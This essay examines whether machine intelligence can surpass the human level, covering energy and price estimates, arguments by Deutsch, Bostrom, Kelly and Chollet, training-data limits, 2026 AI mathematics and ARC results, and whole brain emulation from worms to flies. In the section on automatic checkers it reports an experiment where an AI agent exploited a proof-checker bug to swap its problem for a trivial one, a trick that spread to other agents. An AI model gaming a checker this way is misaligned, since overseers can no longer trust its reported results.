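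Present AI systems can also be compared with the brain directly, since they already do some of the work that people do. Published estimates for an ordinary chatbot answer run from 0.24 to 0.34 watt-hours, according to *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026). A brain uses 0.3 watt-hours in 54 seconds, so the chatbot uses less energy for any answer that a person would need more than a minute to write. Agents, which plan, use other software and check their own work, need much more. KAIST, a South Korean university, found that some agent queries use up to 136.5 times as much energy as a chatbot's, according to *La IA agéntica promete hacer tareas completas por nosotros* (Parolari, 2026). If a chatbot query uses 0.3 watt-hours, such an agent query would use 41, as much as a brain uses in two hours. These figures leave out the energy for training, and Stiefel and Coggan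 do not accept writing text as proof of human-level intelligence. Still, if chips were 10¹⁴ times less efficient than brains at such work, a single answer that takes a person a minute to write would use more electricity than the world generates in a year.

Prices support the same conclusion. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents under 18 months later. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, 0.04 cents buys 4 watt-hours, which a brain uses in 12 minutes. The machine cannot have used more than that on each question unless the company charged less than it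 paid for electricity.

Price is an imperfect guide to energy use, because competition and investors' subsidies also push it down. But Roodman and Bye found it falling six times faster than the price of computing power, so cheaper chips explain only part of the drop. Some of the rest probably comes from better algorithms and smaller models, which do more with the same hardware. The Landauer limit sets the minimum energy needed to erase each bit, but not how many bits a machine has to erase to answer a question.

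Buyers' bills have not necessarily fallen. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared the posted prices of more than 3,000 models and found that quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because newer models reason at greater length and the amount of text they use grows faster than its price falls. Roodman and Bye hold the score fixed and look for the cheapest model that reaches it, so both findings can be true. The energy needed for any given task can keep falling while the newest models use more energy because they reason for longer.

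## Whether intelligence itself stops near the human level

The strongest claim about a ceiling is that no mind of any kind can be more capable than a human one. Deutsch, its best-known defender, bases his argument on what a mind can come to understand rather than on limits on energy and wiring, so it would apply equally to minds made of silicon.

### Universal explainers

Deutsch starts from the fact that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. An old laptop differs from a supercomputer only in speed and memory. Deutsch also holds that a computer could simulate any physical object, including an alien's brain. A person with pen and paper can follow any program, so in principle people could carry out any computation that an alien or machine can.

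Deutsch adds a claim about explanation, because computing something is not the same as understanding it. He argues that some abilities arrive all at once. Roman numerals need new symbols for larger ranges of numbers, but ten digits and a rule about position are enough to write every whole number. Deutsch thinks creating explanations works the same way, so a mind either can't do it at all or can in principle explain anything that has an explanation. In his view, people are "universal explainers", and an AGI could only be another one. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes his prediction that AI will come in "a jump to universality", not from chatbots that get better at imitating people. Siskin, *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, lists points from one of his talks, including "AGIs are people".

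The astronomer Martin Rees disagrees. He suspects that extraterrestrials may understand things as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes, because their brains suit those ideas and ours don't. Deutsch told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a shortage of hardware is "easily fixable by adding more hardware". If the aliens' advantage is some special circuit, people can use a general-purpose computer to do whatever that circuit does, only more slowly.

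One participant in the LessWrong discussion objected that a universal computer needs unlimited memory, which nobody has, and that a limit on memory also limits which theories a person can entertain. "There's no jump to universality because there is no jump to infinity," the participant concluded. Deutsch can answer that paper and computers extend human memory as far as anyone likes. But a person who follows a program on paper may not understand what it does, any more than the man in Searle's room understands Chinese. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough to match the brain. If the brain does that many, a person doing one operation a second would need 32 million years to work through one second of its activity, and it's doubtful that they would understand the thought even with the right output.

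Deutsch must therefore also assume that every explanation can be broken into pieces small enough for a person to understand. The history of science gives this assumption some support. Students now learn in a term what took the best seventeenth-century mathematicians decades to work out, because later mathematicians found better concepts and shorter arguments. But nobody has shown that every idea can be simplified in this way, and one that couldn't be would be the kind Rees has in mind.

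### Speed, numbers and quality

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three ways a machine could outdo people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and much cleverer, in the way that people are cleverer than chimpanzees. Bostrom thought that any of them could eventually build the other two.

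Deutsch's argument rules out only quality superintelligence, and only if "cleverer" means able to understand things that people never could. How much that matters depends on what machines could achieve through speed and numbers alone.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets a deliberately high bar for superintelligence. A machine must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and do so in a tenth of the time or less. Suppose a machine is only as good as a human expert. Thirty thousand copies of it, each running a little over ten times as fast as a person, would get through more work in a year than thirty thousand experts do in ten. On paper, the copies would clear the bar even if they had only ideas that a person could have had.

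In practice the copies would have to coordinate, and some work can't be divided. If 5% of a project has to happen in sequence, no number of copies can finish it more than 20 times faster than one copy could. Making each copy ten times faster raises that limit to 200 times, so extra speed helps even when adding more copies no longer does. Genewein and colleagues leave open which problems large groups of machines can solve, but they find it hard to argue that millions or billions of much faster human-level machines would not amount to superintelligence.

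Whether this would be a difference in kind depends partly on how we define the term. The distinction would hardly matter to anyone competing with a mathematician who could live for ten thousand years and forget nothing, even if that mathematician's only advantages were time and memory.

Rees has a better argument that a difference in quantity can become a difference in kind. Human brains appear to be ordinary primate brains made larger, yet people do calculus and chimpanzees don't. If a threefold increase in size made that difference, another increase might make a comparable one. Deutsch would reply that our ancestors crossed the only threshold, and that beyond it only speed and memory can increase. Nobody can tell from the biology who is right, because there is only one such change to study.

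### Whether there is a single scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, objected in a 2017 essay that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. He argued that intelligence consists of many abilities, which animals and machines have in different proportions. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do. On this view, AI will produce many kinds of minds, each better than ours at some things and worse at others, and there is no single scale of intelligence on which any of them could surpass us.

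Kelly is right that intelligence has many dimensions, and AI systems so far have had very uneven abilities. But comparing two things doesn't require a single scale if one is better on every dimension. A car that is faster, safer and cheaper than another is better however a buyer weighs speed against price. If a machine outdid the best people at nearly every cognitive task, it would be superintelligent even if those tasks couldn't be measured on one scale.

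Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of Genewein's co-authors, proposed a common unit in 2007. They treat intelligence as the ability to do well across all the tasks that a computer could set. An agent π, meaning anything that observes and acts, gets the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program gets about a millionth, so simple environments count for most.

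This measure does have a maximum score, which by definition belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent Hutter had already described. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has seen, favours the simpler ones and plans accordingly. But the formula does not refer to people, so nothing on the scale marks the human level.

The formula places people below AIXI but doesn't show how far below, which weakens it as evidence against a human ceiling. Nobody can calculate anyone's score, since no program can find *K* for every environment. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure the programs. The measure does give a coherent meaning to saying that a machine is more intelligent than a person, which Kelly doubted was possible.

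François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, went further than Kelly in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* quotes it at length. Chollet wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that a human mind is good at the problem of being human, just as an octopus's is good at being an octopus. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems.

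The theorem gives every possible problem equal weight. Suppose someone has to guess the next digit after 0, 1, 0, 1. Half of all possible sequences that begin this way continue with 0 and half with 1, so spotting the pattern doesn't help. Averaged over all possible problems, a person does no better than an octopus or random guessing. People can still put telescopes in orbit because the world isn't a random draw from all possible worlds, and its patterns tend to continue. Legg and Hutter's weights build in that assumption, so their agents don't all get the same score. The theorem doesn't rule out a mind that is better than ours at the problems found in this universe.

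### Diminishing returns

A more modest view is that minds can pass the human level but gain less and less by doing so. This is clearly true of some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, which an ordinary adult can play perfectly. Chollet argued that life in general is a bit like this. People with an IQ of 130 tend to be more successful than people with an IQ of 70, but he saw no evidence that people with 170 achieve more than people with 130. The physicist Richard Feynman reported a score of 126, and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, reported 124. Chollet asked how many of the 50,000 or so people alive with an IQ of 170 or more would solve any problem a tenth as significant as Watson's.

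The comparison neglects how rare such people are. About 2% of people, some 160 million, have an IQ of 130 or more, which is 3,200 for every person with 170. Even if a person with 170 were a thousand times more likely to make a discovery like Watson's, more than three-quarters of such discoveries would still come from the larger group. The range is also narrow, because every person tested has a brain of roughly the same size and design. The flattening that Chollet describes, if it exists, is therefore weak evidence about minds that differ from ours as much as ours do from a chimpanzee's. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, quotes Chollet's complaint that believers treat intelligence as a superpower and calls it a good description of a human "from the perspective of a chimpanzee".

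Chollet's stronger argument, in the summary that Crivello, *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, reproduces, is that most human intelligence is in our civilisation rather than our brains, and that the environment is what holds people back. No single brain has ever designed a greater intelligence than itself. A lone genius among hunter-gatherers would not have invented the computer, and Chollet is surely right that a lone machine on an island wouldn't achieve much either. But AI systems learn from the same books and papers as people do, and can read far more of them. Chollet's argument is also mainly about how quickly machines could improve themselves. Even if he was right to expect steady progress rather than an explosion, steady progress can still go past the human level.

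The best evidence for diminishing returns comes from mathematics. Suppose the only way to solve a puzzle is to try every setting of *n* switches. Each additional switch doubles the work, so a machine a million times faster can handle only about 20 more switches in the same time (2²⁰ is about a million). Many important problems seem to be like this in the worst case, and their difficulty doesn't depend on how intelligent the solver is.

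Two points weaken the conclusion. First, the difficulty rests mostly on unproved conjectures such as P ≠ NP. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI systems have already produced candidate refutations of a stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis. Second, and more importantly, a good answer is often much easier to find than the best one. A delivery company does not need the shortest possible route through a thousand towns. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades without searching every line of play, which no machine will ever do. Showing that a task is beyond any superintelligence would require a proof that even good approximations are too hard to compute, and Genewein and colleagues note that theorists have few such results.

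Chaos limits prediction in a similar way. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles in every period *T*, a forecast that starts with an error δ and can tolerate an error Δ stays useful for a time

*t* = *T* log₂(Δ/δ).

If the errors in a weather forecast doubled every day, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by ten days, and measurements a million times more accurate would extend it by twenty. Even a superintelligence couldn't forecast the weather on a particular afternoon a year ahead.

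In *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, Raye extends the point to ecology and history, arguing that their facts can't be compressed into a formula, only listed. This goes too far, since ecologists do predict some things with simple equations, and climate scientists can say that July will be warmer than January without forecasting any single day. A mind also doesn't have to predict a system to control it, just as a driver who can't foresee every gust of wind can still correct the steering after each one.

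Experiments also take time. A trial that has to follow patients for five years can't finish sooner, however clever its designer, unless someone finds a reliable substitute. This seriously limits how fast a superintelligence could transform medicine or engineering. However, like the limits from complexity and chaos, it applies to people at least as much as to machines. These limits are reasons to doubt that a superintelligence would be all-powerful, but none of them is tied to the human level of intelligence.

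### Pupils and teachers

Training data might also limit language models, because they learn to predict text that people wrote. A perfect imitation of an average chess player would play average chess, so it seems a model trained on human work should be no better than the people who produced it.

Predicting text can be harder than writing it, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2023. Someone can easily multiply 83 by 97 and write "8,051 = 83 × 97", but a model given only "8,051 =" must find the factors to predict the rest. Factoring larger numbers can be beyond any human's ability. So predicting text can require more than human ability, although a model trained to do it may never reach that level.

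A model can also outperform the people it learns from by averaging out their errors. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a network on transcripts of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. It did so at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model favour its most likely choice more strongly. If the model gives move *i* a probability *pᵢ*, then at temperature τ it plays the move with a probability proportional to *pᵢ*^(1/τ). Suppose that in some position half of the players find the best move, 30% make one mistake and 20% make another. At a temperature of 1, the model matches those proportions and is wrong half the time. At 0.1, each probability is raised to the tenth power, and the model plays the best move 99.4% of the time. Lowering the temperature in effect takes a vote among the players, which cancels out many of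 their errors because they made different mistakes in different positions.

Voting doesn't help when most of the players make the same mistake, because a low temperature then makes the model more likely to repeat it. Voting also can't produce a move or an idea that none of the voters thought of.

Learning from checkable rewards is limited by the quality of the checker, not by the skill of a teacher. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts. In 500 attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. Training can then build on that success, even if no person has ever solved the problem. If the model never succeeds, it has nothing to learn from, which is why AlphaProof practises on easier variants of problems it can't solve.

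Automatic checkers can be flawed. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap the problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents protested and tried to alert the organisers. No automatic checker exists for most of what people care about, such as whether a policy is wise or a novel is good. Machines may therefore pass people by a wide margin in mathematics and programming while improving more slowly elsewhere.

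Alexander Lerchner, another of Genewein's co-authors, thinks there may be a deeper problem, which their report calls the "abstraction barrier". The hypothesis is that models recombine concepts that people have already put into words, but cannot form truly new ones from raw experience. The report gives the example of a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. Such a model seems very unlikely to work out general relativity.

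That is probably true, but Newton didn't work out general relativity either. Physicists did so 228 years after his *Principia*, with new mathematics and many new measurements. The thought experiment may show only that nobody can discover much physics from old books. To test for an abstraction barrier, one would have to give a model the same instruments and time, or look at a subject where progress doesn't need instruments.

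### The record up to December 2026

Mathematics is such a subject, and games were an earlier one. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, in 2016. A year later, AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, saw no human games, and after three days of playing against itself beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. People had been refining their play at Go for more than two thousand years. AlphaGo Zero's improvement did not slow at the human level, though Go has fixed rules and every game has a clear winner, so success can be checked perfectly.

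In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. It proved that the equations for a flowing fluid can break down in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, and the proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), hours earlier the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had announced related results with Levent Alpöge, which built on research that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started.

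On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Those points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Many of the best mathematicians of the past 167 years had tried to prove it.

The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. To rule out the kind of trick that the agents at the simulated conference had played, the communities' volunteers checked both that each step followed and that the proof was of the right statement. They used two independent tools to compare the theorem with a version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. They then ran the proof through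 several checking programs, two of which have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof. Sutherland ran one of these checks in under half an hour (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A person who read one line every five seconds for eight hours a day would need about eight years to read the proof.

People contributed a great deal to the result. Alpöge chose the approach and guided the work until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof also depends on Mathlib, a library of checked mathematics that volunteers have built over years. But people working without AI had not found a proof.

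The proof is strong evidence against the idea that a model trained on human text can't get beyond what people already know. It is weaker evidence against an abstraction barrier, since a person had stated the problem and people had invented most of the concepts around it. The Lean and Mathlib communities expect mathematicians to spend time explaining "the new ideas in this proof". If those ideas include new concepts, and not just a very long combination of old ones, there will be little reason to believe in an abstraction barrier in mathematics.

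This does not contradict Deutsch's view. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed a version of only 76,000 lines, which appeared five days after the first. At the same five seconds a line, reading it would take about two weeks. Deutsch would expect a shorter version like this if every explanation can be shortened enough for a human to follow.

### New puzzles and the role of memory

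Critics have long suspected that AI systems do well on tasks like those in their training and badly on anything new. Chollet designed the ARC tests to measure this. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, puts players in small games without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize foundation launched the test in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%.

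By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On 96% of the levels it needed fewer actions than the median human test-taker. The standard set-up carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the adapted one also preserves its internal reasoning from one move to the next. In November a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the adapted set-up, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*. It scored 70.3% with the standard one, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

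Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to the software around the model. But that software let the model keep its own train of thought between moves, as human players do, and didn't supply any answers. The adapted result seems fairer for comparing abilities, while the standard result is better for comparing models from different companies.

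The gap between the scores also bears on whether memory can make a difference in kind. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% with the standard set-up and 98.4% with the adapted one. The only change was how much of its earlier thinking the model could use. Deutsch would rightly call this a difference in memory only, but in practice it took the model from failing most of the test to passing nearly all of it.

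People still lead in some areas. Genewein and colleagues say the weaknesses of current models include learning continually from experience, working with very long stretches of material and planning reliably. People also learn from far less data. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but expected "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world, and thought it would do best where answers can be checked. The ARC results are consistent with his view, because even a game with hidden rules has a definite end and way to win.

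### Which ceilings are left

The games and the proofs show that a machine can surpass the people it learned from. It can do more than speed up what people already know how to do, since the proofs solved problems that had defeated everyone for 167 years. None of the companies involved behaves as though a ceiling were near. For example, OpenAI proposed in *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November 2026, that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

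Whether a single machine can outdo the best people at nearly everything is still open. Present systems fall short, mostly on tasks that lack a good automatic checker. One could reasonably cite these tasks as evidence for a long plateau, but such a plateau would result from how engineers train machines, and a better training method could end it. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts large groups of machines working together.

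Greater intelligence also brings diminishing returns, though how much they diminish depends on the task. The returns diminish severely in long-range weather forecasting but, so far, not in mathematics. For most tasks in between, such as running a company or designing a drug, nobody has measured how much better a mind well above the human level would do.

Deutsch's ceiling is the hardest to test. To refute it, someone would have to find an explanation that a machine understands but no person ever could, however much time, teaching and equipment they had. Showing that nobody has understood it so far would not be enough, since someone might next century. His claim could well be true, but even then machines could make every important discovery from now on, with people taking years to understand each one.

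## Copying the brain's structure: connectomes and emulation

Machines may be able to surpass the brain, but the brain could still be worth copying. The most literal way to copy it is whole brain emulation, which means mapping a brain, modeling its parts on a computer and running the model. This needs less theory than any other route to AGI, but the builders would still have to know which parts of the brain matter, which nobody knows yet.

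A model can behave like a person without being an emulation of their brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either recall the memory or report that it had none, because it would work the way the writer's brain does.

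### From a living brain to a running model

Researchers first record neurons in a living animal, often by altering its genes so that active neurons glow under a microscope. They then kill the animal, preserve its brain with chemicals and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope photographs every slice. Software lines up the pictures and traces each neuron from one slice to the next, but it sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together, so people have to check its work. This checking, known as proofreading, takes more labour than any other step.

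A connectome is a map of the connections between neurons in a brain. To build a model from it, programmers write equations for each neuron, link the equations as the map shows, and choose values for the unknown quantities. They can test the model by comparing its activity with brain recordings they didn't use to build it, or by attaching it to a simulated body and watching what it does.

Choosing the values is hard because a connectome leaves out a lot. It gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that it doesn't give the exact strength of a synapse, the delay in crossing it or the electrical properties of the cells on either side. Electron microscopes also reveal little about chemistry, such as which receptors a synapse has. Neurons release chemicals that drift beyond the synapse and change how other cells behave.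 When researchers stimulated neurons in a worm's head and measured the signals between 23,433 pairs, the signals often took different paths from those the wiring suggested, partly because of these chemicals. Jakob Macke, a computational neuroscientist, told Michigan Public (2024) that a connectome shows how information could flow, but not which route it takes.

### The worm

*C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons. In 1986, after 15 years of work, a team in Cambridge published a map of the connections between these neurons. The team had traced the neurons by hand with coloured pens on printed photographs of slices from five worms.

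Forty years later, nobody has fully emulated the worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has built a simulated worm that can crawl. BAAIWorm, from 2024, models 136 of the worm's neurons in detail and connects them to a body that zigzags towards an attractive chemical. Neither reproduces the worm's full behaviour, which includes learning to avoid smells it associates with harm.

Critics of emulation often bring up the worm. The obstacle to emulating it is a lack of data, not computing power. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. But nobody has recorded more than about half of the worm's neurons at once, partly because the animal keeps bending and swinging its head. One group trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity for up to about 20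 seconds. They estimated that predicting two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

This history shows that a wiring map is not enough for emulation, but not that emulation is impossible. The worm is in some ways an awkward place to start, because most of its neurons don't fire pulses and it relies unusually heavily on chemical signals that drift between cells. Still, it has the smallest nervous system that anyone has tried to emulate, and after four decades no one has fully succeeded.

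### The fly

Fruit flies have given better results. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated about 127,400 neurons from the connectome of an adult fly's brain. Every neuron follows the same two equations:

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*₀))/*T* and d*g*/d*t* = −*g*/τ

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, *V*₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts and *g* is the input from other neurons. Input pushes the voltage up or down, and the voltage drifts back to rest over about *T* = 20 milliseconds. When a connected neuron fires, *g* rises by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two if the connection is excitatory, or falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. This change then fades over about τ = 5 milliseconds. If *v* reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets.

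Because *g* fades faster than *v* can respond, only about 16% of each jump shows up in the voltage. A resting neuron's voltage has to rise 7 millivolts for it to fire, so it needs input from about 160 synapses at the same moment, since 7/(0.16 × 0.275) ≈ 160.

Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number, the 0.275. They chose it so that strong input from sugar-sensing neurons would make one motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. The other values came from the connectome, software that predicts which chemical each neuron releases, and earlier studies.

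To check whether the wiring mattered, the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random. The sugar signal activated the motor neuron in every simulation with the real strengths, but in one of 100 with shuffled strengths.

Shiu and colleagues also used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the feeding tube extend, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types predicted to have no effect, 4 had one. The model was right about 95% of the types, but guessing "no effect" every time would have been right for 87%. Over all 164 predictions tested, the model was right 91% of the time. Without the light experiment it was right 84% of the time, which is the fairer figure. One correct prediction led to a discovery about a group of taste neurons. Earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt,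 but the model predicted that they discourage feeding, and experiments confirmed it.

This is impressive for such a crude model, but it covers only feeding and grooming. Even the strongest sugar signal tested activated just 455 neurons. The rest stay silent unless something excites them, so the model can't show what happens when one neuron quietens another that would normally be active. It also leaves out learning and most chemical signalling.

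A model of the fly's visual system went further by predicting the activity of neurons in living flies from wiring measured in a dead one. Its creators also trained it to detect motion in film clips by adjusting 734 numbers, although NeurIPS's *Simulating the brain and body of the fruit fly*, the abstract of a talk by one of them, credits the predictions to "only measurements of its connectivity". The approach worked because they had a good idea of what the circuit was for, which nobody has for most of the human cortex.

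### Flies that play video games

On 3 September 2026 an international team announced the connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system. It maps 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). It is the first connectome to include a fly's brain and nerve cord (the counterpart of a spinal cord) with the neck between them intact, so researchers can now trace the wiring from the eyes to the legs.

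Within days, people posted videos of the fly's connectome playing computer games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) quotes Alex Wormuth, who set up the connectome to play the shooting game Doom. In his setup, each frame stimulates sensory neurons, a program turns the resulting activity into game controls, and damage to the player stimulates two of the fly's dopamine cells. In another developer's video, the connectome controls Super Mario, who jumps around and repeatedly bumps into walls.

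These videos reveal little about flies. Mineault looked for the code behind them and found that most don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of one that plays Beat Saber, a game of hitting blocks in time to music, said that it had learned a single track and barely used its visual input. Mineault wrote that "the connectome is beside the point" in some other demonstrations, where developers trained a flexible program on top of it or adjusted its connections until the game went well.

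A few weeks earlier, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, had shown how misleading this kind of success can be. They used a worm's connectome to control a simulated fly's body. They randomly connected 148 sensors on the body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, and trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for six legs. The simulated fly walked much like a real one, even though worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network would have done just as well as the connectome, since the artificial network did all the learning, but they don't report testing this. The journal's reviewers asked for more analysis but agreed with the main point, that realistic behaviour doesn't show that a brain model is realistic. Shuffling the connections, as Shiu and colleagues did, is a much better test.

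### From flies to people

Researchers have imaged only small pieces of mammal brains in enough detail to trace their wiring. The largest dense reconstruction from a mouse covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons, and researchers have proofread around 2% of them. The largest human reconstruction is about the same size, and its first release included only 104 fully proofread neurons.

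The work needed to map a whole brain is easy to estimate. A cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ cubes measuring 10 nanometres on each side, so at two bytes per cube its images take up 2 petabytes, or 2 million gigabytes. The male fly's 166,700 neurons took 44 years of labour, or about half an hour each at 2,000 working hours a year. But mouse neurons are larger and more complicated, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreading the local branches of one cortical neuron can take 40 hours.

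| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the brain | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Brain volume (cubic millimetres) | 0.04 | 500 | 1.2 million |
| Images (petabytes) | 0.08 | 1,000 | 2.4 million |
| Years of proofreading, at 30 minutes a neuron | 35 | 17,500 | 21.5 million |
| Years of proofreading, at 40 hours a neuron | – | 1.4 million | 1.7 billion |

The true figure for a mouse is between the last two rows, because three-quarters of its neurons are in the cerebellum and most of those are small. At $10 an hour, the range is $350 million to $28 billion. According to Schons, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that proofreading a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. It expected the imaging to cost another $200 million to $300 million and to take 20 electron microscopes five years. The whole project would take up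 to 17 years.

Those numbers may already be out of date. PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google, reportedly makes proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality images, which would cut its cost from $28 billion to about $330 million. Other groups have found ways to swell brain tissue until its synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope, and to label each neuron with its own combination of proteins so that software can tell neighbours apart. Schons now thinks these advances could produce a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million, though another estimate in the same essay is in the low hundreds of millions. Both figures are guesses, because nobody has yet combined these methods on a whole mouse brain. The main demonstration of the protein labels covered a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, or a fifty-thousandth of the brain.

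Even if proofreading were 84 times faster than the 40-hour rate, a human brain would still cost about $410 billion to proofread. The uncompressed images would fill about a seventh of the world's digital storage, although compression could shrink them more than a hundredfold.

### Hardware and missing data

Running the model is a smaller problem. Schons estimates that simulating a mouse brain with the simplest model neurons would take about 20 GPUs, the chips that run most AI, and a human brain about 20,000. These numbers are uncertain, since Schons's figure for the mouse is at least 50 times higher than the one in the report Schons co-wrote. Most of the chips' time would go to moving data between memory and processors, and between one chip and another.

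Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have already simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 GPUs. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a brain, and it was not a copy of one. Schons notes that the researchers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which is far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth as many synapses as a real one has.

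Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is experimental data. No one has recorded every neuron in any animal's brain. For mammals this may never be possible, because brain tissue scatters light and a microscope can pick out single cells only to a depth of about 1.5 millimetres. The best mouse recordings cover about a million of the animal's 70 million neurons. Anyone who wants to emulate a mammal's brain will therefore have to work out how most neurons behave from their shape and chemistry alone.

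The plan is to learn how to do that in small animals, where researchers can measure both. One team has recorded about 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and then scanned the same fish's brain. Schons thinks a good emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons could arrive in three to eight years for about $100 million. A convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Many forecasts have AGI arriving by other routes before then, and Schons says the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later still. The price for the human emulation also looks low, since Schons's own extrapolation puts the first human connectome alone at about $100 billion.

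### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Past promises to simulate the human brain are a reason for caution. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 and said in 2009 that scientists could build a human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union backed the Human Brain Project, which Markram had helped to found and whose best-known goal was to simulate the human brain. It was supposed to receive about €1 billion over a decade. The following year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its management and narrow focus. The project turned towards brain atlases, software and shared computing, and ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain.

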